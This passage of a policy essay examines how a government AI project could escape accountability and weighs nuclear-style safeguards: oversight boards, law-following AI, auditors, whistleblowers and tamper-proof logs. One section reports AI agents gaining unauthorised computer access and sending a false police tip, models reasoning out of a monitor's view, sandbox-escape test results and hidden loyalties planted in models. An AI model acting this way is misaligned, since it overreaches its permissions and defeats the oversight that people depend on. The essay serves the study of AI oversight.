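With human staff, the job takes 500 analysts 50 working days if each reads 400 messages a day. During those ten weeks, some of them will probably ask for the order in writing, and others may go to the agency's inspector general, a member of Congress or a reporter. Managers also need desks and salaries for 500 people, which leaves a record in the budget.

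Now suppose AI does the reading and five officials supervise it. With enough chips, the AI could finish within a day. The head of the agency would need only those five people to cooperate, and could choose them for their loyalty.

If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of exposing the order, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that any one person exposes the order | With 500 analysts | With five officials |
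|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.05% |

These probabilities are made up, and real people do not decide independently. Analysts will find it easier to comply if all their colleagues do, while one open refusal may encourage others. Managers can also divide the work so that few analysts understand its purpose, as Groves did with the bomb. Pressure to conform and divided work could both make 500 people a weaker restraint than the table suggests. The five officials would still be a weaker restraint than the 500, particularly if the agency's head had picked them.

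The history of nuclear weapons suggests that we should not expect too much from human conscience. The wartime scientists who objected did not stop the bomb, and most of the people who worked on it had no idea what it was. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check throughout history. That is probably true of coups, which can fail if enough soldiers stay in their barracks, but less true of secret programmes in which each person does a small and apparently harmless task.

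AI could leave better evidence than people do, since a computer can record every message it opens and every instruction it receives. In this example, though, the five officials would control those records.

### Whether other restraints would still work

Unlike exclusive access, open loyalty doesn't require AI well ahead of what others have. The agency in the example only needs AI that can read messages as well as an analyst can. A company across the country may have a slightly better model, but the protesters can't use it to stop the search. Having several developers would still help, since one of them might refuse the work, but the agency could then go to the next, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic held out. With a single national project, there would be no supplier to refuse, and Forethought judges the risk of a coup to be significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier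 AI.

Courts could still declare the search illegal, but only if somebody brought a case. That person would have to know about the search and show that it had affected them, and secrecy makes both difficult. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their rulings. When a court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to consider environmental effects in 1971, the Commission's chairman chose not to appeal and told the industry to adapt. An agency head who ignored a similar order would normally need subordinates to ignore it too, but if AI had replaced most subordinates, fewer people would have to ignore it.

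Elections are a stronger restraint than they may appear, at least in the United States, where the thousands of local officials who run them do not work for the president. A government could not replace all those officials with its own AI without anyone noticing. But voters cannot punish a government for a programme they have never heard of, and files on protest organisers would help a government win the next election unfairly.

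The best remaining safeguard for now is probably that armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. Forethought's military scenarios mostly depend on fully autonomous weapons being in wide use. These weapons would not need to replace a whole army, though, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

A government can also do a lot of harm without soldiers. Its office staff could use surveillance files to threaten people with embarrassment, open tax inquiries into them or refuse them permits. AI is likely to take over much of this work before it can replace an infantry unit, so the surveillance agency may stop needing staff who could refuse orders years before the army stops needing soldiers who could.

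### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One way to restore the lost restraint would be to train AI to refuse illegal orders too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would reject both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. O'Keefe and his colleagues call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and think that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

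Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to turn each law into code, which is hardly possible when a statute uses a word like "reasonable". Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language and look up changes in the law. A future agent could also consult a human lawyer about a hard case.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, prefer law to morality as the standard because elected legislatures can change the law, it comes from a fairly small set of authoritative texts, and courts can settle disputes over its meaning. They also think preventing lawbreaking is especially important when the government is the user, because legal immunity protects many officials from lawsuits and a president can pardon those who commit crimes. An AI agent has no fear of prison and no reputation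 to lose, so the threat of punishment would not restrain it as it restrains a human analyst.

In the surveillance example, a law-following agent would find that the agency had no warrants and refuse to search the messages. The five officials could then look for another model, retrain this one or bring in human analysts. Each would take time and probably involve more people, so a refusal could be useful even if it only delayed the search.

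It is hard to decide who should tell the agent what is lawful. If it accepts the word of the official giving the order, it provides no restraint. The agency's lawyers may know the law better, but they work for the head of the agency. Workshop participants discussed having agents predict how a court would rule. That would make the agents more independent, but a wrong prediction could block a lawful operation in an emergency, and many people would object to software overruling an elected government. Forethought adds that military leaders could use AI to write legal arguments designed to persuade the systems they command. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court might give an agent opposite instructions, each claiming to be acting lawfully.

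The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records shows how hard this can be. Judges on a secret court approved the programme from 2006. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its existence, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A law-following agent working at the agency in 2010 would have seen valid court orders and would probably have carried on. It also would not have leaked anything, because leaking was a crime. Training AI to follow the law might restore the refusals of a conscientious official, but not the disclosures of someone willing to break the law.

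The law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem of actions that are harmless when a person performs them but damaging when AI performs them at superhuman speed or scale. A police officer can usually watch a public street or read what someone has posted online. AI could do both for an entire population at once, and existing law might not clearly forbid it. The phrase "any lawful use" mattered so much in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because an agent that followed the law perfectly would have accepted any surveillance that Congress had not prohibited.

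Perfect obedience to the law would also cause problems. The workshop's participants noted that people often resent complete enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Developers would have to decide how strictly an agent should apply each law, and whether it should follow a statute's literal wording or its purpose. In a secret project, the people running it would make these political choices.

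The same people could also train the restraint out of the model, or never put it in. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before an agent receives government power, someone should verify that it obeys the law even when its users tell it to break it. The value of this check would depend on whether the testers were independent and tested the version of the model the government was using.

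### When the AI serves nobody's goals

An AI project could also fail to serve its controllers. Training might leave a model with aims that no one chose, and the model might hide them or pursue them only when it had the opportunity. Forethought points out that plotters could still stage a coup with the help of an AI that only appeared loyal, and then lose power to the AI.

By 2026, models had begun to act against their developers' wishes, though on a much smaller scale than trying to take over a country. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Both incidents show that an owner's control over its AI is incomplete.

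Developers try to catch such behaviour with monitors, which are often other AI models that check what an agent does and read its written reasoning. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, judged that existing techniques largely worked well, but identified more than twenty ways they could get worse. By December it had found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its technical report, adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

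An AI project could come to serve its controllers partly because models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to check. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

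AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The results show that watching a model's actions is becoming a less reliable way to control it, though they do not show that Claude would try to escape in ordinary use.

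This would make it harder to hold the officials in charge of a state-run project responsible. If investigators found that its AI had been compiling files on protesters, the officials could say the model had malfunctioned. To check this, investigators would need to examine the model, its instructions and its training records, and the officials would control access to all three.

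## Proposed safeguards for a state-run AI project, tested against the nuclear record

Since 2024, several researchers have designed safeguards to stop the people who run a government AI project from controlling all the evidence about it. Most of these designs borrow from nuclear institutions, so it matters how closely AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy. Nothing in the nuclear field resembles releasing a powerful tool for anyone to use. A president who orders a missile launch causes harm directly, within about half an hour, whereas a chief executive who releases a model may cause harm much later, through what strangers do with it. Gibbons still finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person.

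Private companies developed frontier AI, and much of the economy now uses it, whereas in 1946 the US government owned nearly all the fissionable material and the plants that made it, so Congress could give the whole technology to one commission. *Who should hold the keys?* (Berger, 2026) reports the film-maker Marshall Herskovitz's argument that private companies did much of the nuclear work too, under federal control, and that the country still led the world. But the weapons contractors ran government plants for a single customer. If Congress made all advanced AI research secret from the moment it was created, as it did with nuclear weapons data, it would outlaw the ordinary business of an industry. Overseers might also be reluctant to shut down a widely used model because its customers would complain within hours.

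In the late 1940s, the armed forces had to get bombs from the civilian Commission before they could use any. A government can count its bombs, because each one contains scarce material that somebody has to produce. The weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces) are a file that anyone with access can copy, so civilian custody of a model would do little to restrain the armed forces if a military network already held a copy.

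Nuclear overseers have also had more time. The nuclear safety board could spend six years pressing for changes to one building at Savannah River because the building was still there. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so a committee's findings in January may not describe the system in use by summer. Unlike a bomb, AI can also help design its successor, and it does a growing share of its builders' work, which leaves fewer people who could object or testify.

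Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends borrowing from nuclear institutions because frontier AI depends on huge, expensive and visible data centres. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A government could therefore find out who can train a frontier model and set conditions for doing so. Belfield concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for such data centres.

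Even if he is right about the hardware, finding a data centre does not reveal what its AI is for. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but that no physical traces distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to controlling the people in charge of a project than to inspecting the technology.

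### Four designs

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a state-run AI project less dangerous if it happens, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. Her main answer is a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would have to stop before training a new model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. At each stop, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. She expects long pauses, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2025.

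Any employee who suspected an imminent danger could also halt a training run. The request would go to a duty officer who has no contact with the model, so that the model's output could not influence the officer's decision. Toyota similarly lets its assembly workers stop the production line. A spy or a disgruntled employee could misuse this power, so longer pauses would need approval from more senior people and eventually from the board. The president could order a halt too.

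She would also separate the people who build the AI from those who track foreign progress, since the builders might exaggerate a rival's lead to justify going faster. Finally, she wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research. If it made development 30 times faster, human reviewers might need at least 30 times as many hours to keep up.

Her board would judge technical safety, and she leaves the concentration of power out of her proposals. A model trained to put the president's orders above the law could therefore pass every checkpoint if it reliably behaved as trained.

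*America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, deals with abuse of power more directly. It warns that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Its proposal is based on the nuclear chain of command, which has to balance speed, security and democratic accountability. Junior officials could make some narrowly defined decisions quickly, while other decisions would go to someone more accountable to voters. If a model became persuasive enough, nobody on the project would be allowed to use it alone. But the proposal leaves open how many people must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how to remove a compromised leader.

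The nuclear chain of command is a poor model for restraining the person at the top. Gibbons notes that an American president can order a launch alone, though some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. The officers below the president check that the order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. A launch order is also a narrow choice about where to aim and whether to fire, as Gladstone itself observes, whereas a person can ask an AI for almost anything. A rule that two people must approve every instruction would also apply to millions of harmless requests, so somebody would have to decide which requests were dangerous.

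Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the leading companies. He compares it with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and the Americans kept the greatest access. Washington would probably make the decisions, but it would have to consult its partners, who could withdraw. They would have some leverage because Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies supply essential parts of the chip industry. In his judgement, the allied project ranks above private and national ones for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. He ranks the national project first only for security.

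Belfield contrasts this plan with the Manhattan Project, which he says gave allies no part in decisions. Britain did have a formal say over the bomb's use, but Congress still cut Britain off from the technology in 1946, which makes the precedent more discouraging. By then the British had handed over their research and had little left to withhold. Chip suppliers would be in a stronger position, because the project would keep needing new chips.

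Forethought's proposals are meant to reduce the danger of a coup. Davidson and his co-authors want any central project to answer to legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments, and they prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation. Access to AI would depend on what it can do. Most people would get AI that gives strategic advice, while those who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first. Employees and auditors would share access to the AI that does AI research, so that no small group could secretly build loyalties into the next model. Military AI would stay restricted, and several government bodies would oversee it.

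If the project kept a strategically useful model from the public, trusted outsiders, including legislators from more than one party, would get the same access as the head of state. An administration could no longer give its own party a powerful new model before an election and leave out the opposition. But the safeguard would work only if the administration kept sharing the model when it had the most to gain by stopping.

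| Design | Who could stop the project | Who could object or leave | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The board at checkpoints, the president, and any employee briefly | Inspectors and risk assessors | A technically safe model that serves the wrong people |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Several approvers, whom it does not identify | Researchers with a duty to report problems | An improper order from someone who outranks the approvers |
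| Belfield | The US government | Allies and companies | A decision for which Washington would risk losing its partners |
| Forethought | Senior officials who check one another, with oversight from courts and legislators | Auditors, employees and other trusted outsiders | Misuse by a leader who has already cut off the others' access |

### Would a civilian board be independent?

Hastings-Woodhouse models her board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president would nominate experts to her board, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three of the five could belong to one party. By 2026 the nuclear board had only one of its five members left, and it seems a president could disable such a board by leaving its seats empty.

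But her board would have the power to block training, while the nuclear safety board can only advise, so the weapons plants kept running as its members left. If the law required the new board's approval before each stage of training, empty seats would stop the project. A president who wanted the AI would then have a reason to nominate people the Senate could accept. On a board of five, a two-thirds majority means four votes, so three members from the president's party could not approve a model on their own.

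A president could still appoint loyal members or dismiss disloyal ones. Congress could forbid dismissal without good cause, as it did for the atomic energy commissioners in 1946, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way. The Super Intelligence Force has no such protection, since the president created it and can abolish it. Party balance might also matter less than it appears, because for decades Democrats and Republicans in Congress both wanted more nuclear weapons.

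Choosing the experts would be difficult too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from independent safety organisations, but a president could call such a board biased because its members were already worried about AI. Recruiting from the project's own laboratories would be worse, because those experts would have a stake in the work, as most of Stimson's scientific advisers did.

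Some people would object to letting five unelected experts overrule an elected president. Truman was free to reject the commissioners' advice on the hydrogen bomb. The AI board's authority would come from a law passed by an elected Congress, and the board could only block actions, not order anyone to build or use a model. That is a fairly modest power, though a president might not see it that way during a war.

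Congress would have to widen the board's task to protect the public against a misuse of power. Before approving a model, the board could check that the model specification matches the purpose in the statute and does not put any official above the law. This would involve lawyers as well as engineers, and more political argument than Hastings-Woodhouse wants. The narrow remit she proposes makes the board easier to defend as neutral, but leaves somebody else to decide whose goals the AI serves.

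### Could Congress question the project without becoming its advocate?

A new joint committee on AI would have to compete for technical staff with companies that pay far more than Congress does. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests bringing in experts on fellowships and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995. It also proposes giving GAO, Congress's auditor, the capacity to examine secret uses of AI. Both agencies could help several committees, so knowledge of the project would not be limited to one group of members.

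Expertise did not make the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sceptical of the nuclear programme. An AI committee would probably attract members who had data centres or national laboratories in their states, or who were especially worried about China. Term limits might keep members from growing too close to the project, but would also leave the committee with less experience.

A better protection would be a second committee with the same right to documents and no responsibility for the project's growth. A committee responsible for courts and civil liberties could give AI engineers a hearing, as the Senate's pollution subcommittee did for Gofman and Tamplin. Sharing secrets with more legislators would increase the risk of leaks, but the few dozen with clearance would be a small group compared with the project's staff and contractors.

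Congress would also need a way to block decisions it opposes. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, that has often meant withholding money. *America's Superintelligence Project* proposes funding the project with "no-year" money, which an agency can keep until it spends it, and this would weaken Congress's power to withhold funds. Gladstone has a good reason for the proposal, because annual budget disputes could freeze work during a race with China. It acknowledges that Congress gives up some of its budget power by agreeing to such funding.

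Another part of Gladstone's plan would weaken Congress further. The big cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Gladstone therefore wants private investors to keep paying for more capable AI, in return for some of the profits, while the government pays for security, control of the AI and oversight. If Congress then refused to fund the government's share, it would cut the safeguards, while work on more powerful models could continue with private money.

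Congress could make the project illegal beyond a certain scale unless a new law authorised the next step. The project's supporters would then have to win a vote, whereas today opponents of a presidential policy usually need enough votes to override a veto. Legislators might move too slowly in an emergency. They might also approve every request, as they did during the Cold War, but their votes would at least be on the record.

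Any of these rules could go into the defence or intelligence bills that Congress considers every year, a route Forethought recommends. Congress created the nuclear safety board in a defence bill in 1988.

### Could cleared inspectors see enough?

Forethought argues that auditors need a model's weights and training data to find out whom it serves. Ideally they would also see the training code and a detailed history of changes to it. A visit to the data centre would not reveal a secret loyalty, and the model's ordinary behaviour might not either if someone inserted the loyalty with a technique that leaves little trace.

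Auditors also need to know that the model they examined is the one in use. They can calculate a digital fingerprint from the weights immediately after training and store copies in several safe places. If anyone alters the weights, their fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. This method would not reveal a loyalty that was there from the start, and every legitimate update would need a new inspection and a new fingerprint. If updates were frequent, inspectors would have to work almost continuously beside the developers, which could make them less independent.

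Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have. She also suggests a special inspector general, a watchdog for a single programme, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescues. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can read unclassified versions. Similar reports on the AI project would reach more people than a briefing for a few legislators.

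The nuclear record suggests that a right of access may not be enough. The nuclear safety board has that right, and officials still refused it information in 2026. An AI law could discourage refusals by requiring inspectors to certify, before each new stage of training, that they had received everything they asked for. Officials might complain that inspectors were holding up urgent work over trivial documents, so a court that can handle secrets would need to settle disputes quickly.

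Inspectors also need an independent standard to judge against. GAO had none when it investigated the X-ray laser, and relied on Livermore's official statements. A single AI project would create a similar problem, because its staff would know far more than any outsider about hiding and detecting loyalties. Forethought therefore wants researchers to share their detection methods with auditors. That would help, but project staff would still know which methods the auditors were using.

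### Where could a whistleblower go?

Employees may notice problems that an inspection misses. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent process based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, would review a complaint. To keep the employee anonymous, someone else could present the case. The employee could also appeal.

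Such a process might have helped Roy Woodruff at Livermore. But she would draw the panel from the project's internal auditors, so critics could distrust its findings, as they distrusted the Atomic Energy Commission's findings on the treatment of Gofman and Tamplin.

Staff who took concerns outside the project would face legal risk. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which could be hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. One proposed remedy is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That might still not cover an engineer who discovered that a model put the president's orders above a court's, because the engineer might not foresee a catastrophe.

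Forethought wants employees in national security to be able to speak to Congress. *America's Superintelligence Project* adds that overseers should talk to researchers constantly, without going through managers. Dozens of officials and researchers had complained to Gladstone that AI companies filtered what the government heard. Regular conversations would also protect dissenters, because researchers who already met the overseers every week would not have to draw attention to themselves by asking for a meeting.

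The protection would have to cover security clearances as well as jobs. The Commission ended Oppenheimer's influence by taking away his clearance, and an AI project could do the same to an engineer without firing them. Someone outside the project should therefore decide any clearance case that follows a complaint.

The person who receives the complaint must also be able to act on it. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a legislator could reveal a serious abuse that an engineer could not. Colleagues could still punish the legislator, and a disclosure might help an enemy. But even the threat of speaking can have an effect, as Albert Engel showed in 1945.

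### One project or several?

All these checks might be easier to maintain if no single project had the best AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising development would probably do more harm than good. Competing companies must offer customers good products to survive, but a project without Western competitors would have less reason to sell its best models and would share its AI only as long as its rules required it to. Fewer outsiders would understand the technology well enough to expose wrongdoing, and the project would grow closer to the government. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful.

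The main reply is that rivalry makes developers careless. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a version of Anthropic's safety policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping without fearing that a domestic competitor would continue. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning against centralisation, acknowledges that having many developers may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

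More developers could also mean more attempts that risk disaster. If each attempt to train a much more powerful model carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, one project making four attempts would run a total risk of about 4 percent, while four projects making four attempts each would run a combined risk of about 15 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the attempts are equally dangerous and independent. But a developer that discovered how to make the next model safe could share the method and lower everyone's risk.

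The argument about security is less clear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more attractive target. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects. Forethought thinks the government could probably secure several projects, though its researchers say they are not experts on this. They are also unsure how centralisation would affect the race with China, which might respond by centralising too.

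Much of the disagreement depends on which disaster people think is more likely. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, and acknowledge that many others would put it higher. Someone who thinks people are likely to lose control of AI may accept a dangerous concentration of power in return for a slower, more careful project, while someone more afraid of a dictator will want rivals to survive.

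The nuclear record suggests that having several projects helps only if they are independent. Livermore and Los Alamos were rivals, but both wanted more tests and depended on the same budget. Private AI companies are more independent than the two labs were, although when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon just went to another supplier.

Forethought also describes a compromise in which a central project would carry out only the first, most expensive stage of training and safety tests. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. This split is useful because a model learns whose instructions to follow in the later stages. The government would control how powerful models became, while several companies would write the specifications for the models the public uses. But the project would still hold the original weights, so a government could secretly train its own version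 unless outsiders monitored its computers.

### Using AI to oversee AI

AI could help the people who oversee the government. Forethought proposes that the government keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. If an agency used AI to search private messages, the log would show who gave the order, when, and what the AI did. Software would automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee.

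The developers could not easily do this job. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid companies to keep data about how officials use their models. It also argues that AI is easier to audit than people because it writes out its reasoning, but that advantage is shrinking as models do more without writing it out. Records of instructions and actions would be more dependable than records of a model's apparent reasoning.

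Logs would restrain the people in charge only if those people could not edit them. The computers would have to send copies to several outside bodies as the work happened, so that each body could check its copy against the others. Sharing the logs would be dangerous if they contained private messages that the agency should never have read. A committee could hold a record of who searched what and need a judge's permission to see the messages themselves.

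Forethought goes further and suggests that AI should alert independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup. A false alarm could expose a lawful secret operation, and an enemy might learn to trigger false alarms. A leader planning a coup would presumably try to remove the function first, but removing it would change the model's fingerprint, which might alert the auditors.

No committee could read all these records without AI of its own. Congress would need models capable of analysing the project's work, cleared staff who could question the models' conclusions, and secure computers that the project did not run. It would also need a reason to trust the auditing model, which could have a hidden loyalty too. As long as several developers exist, Congress can use one company's AI to examine another's. If a single national project had the only frontier AI, Congress would have to rely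 on older models, which might miss a hidden loyalty, or on the project's own models, which might share it.
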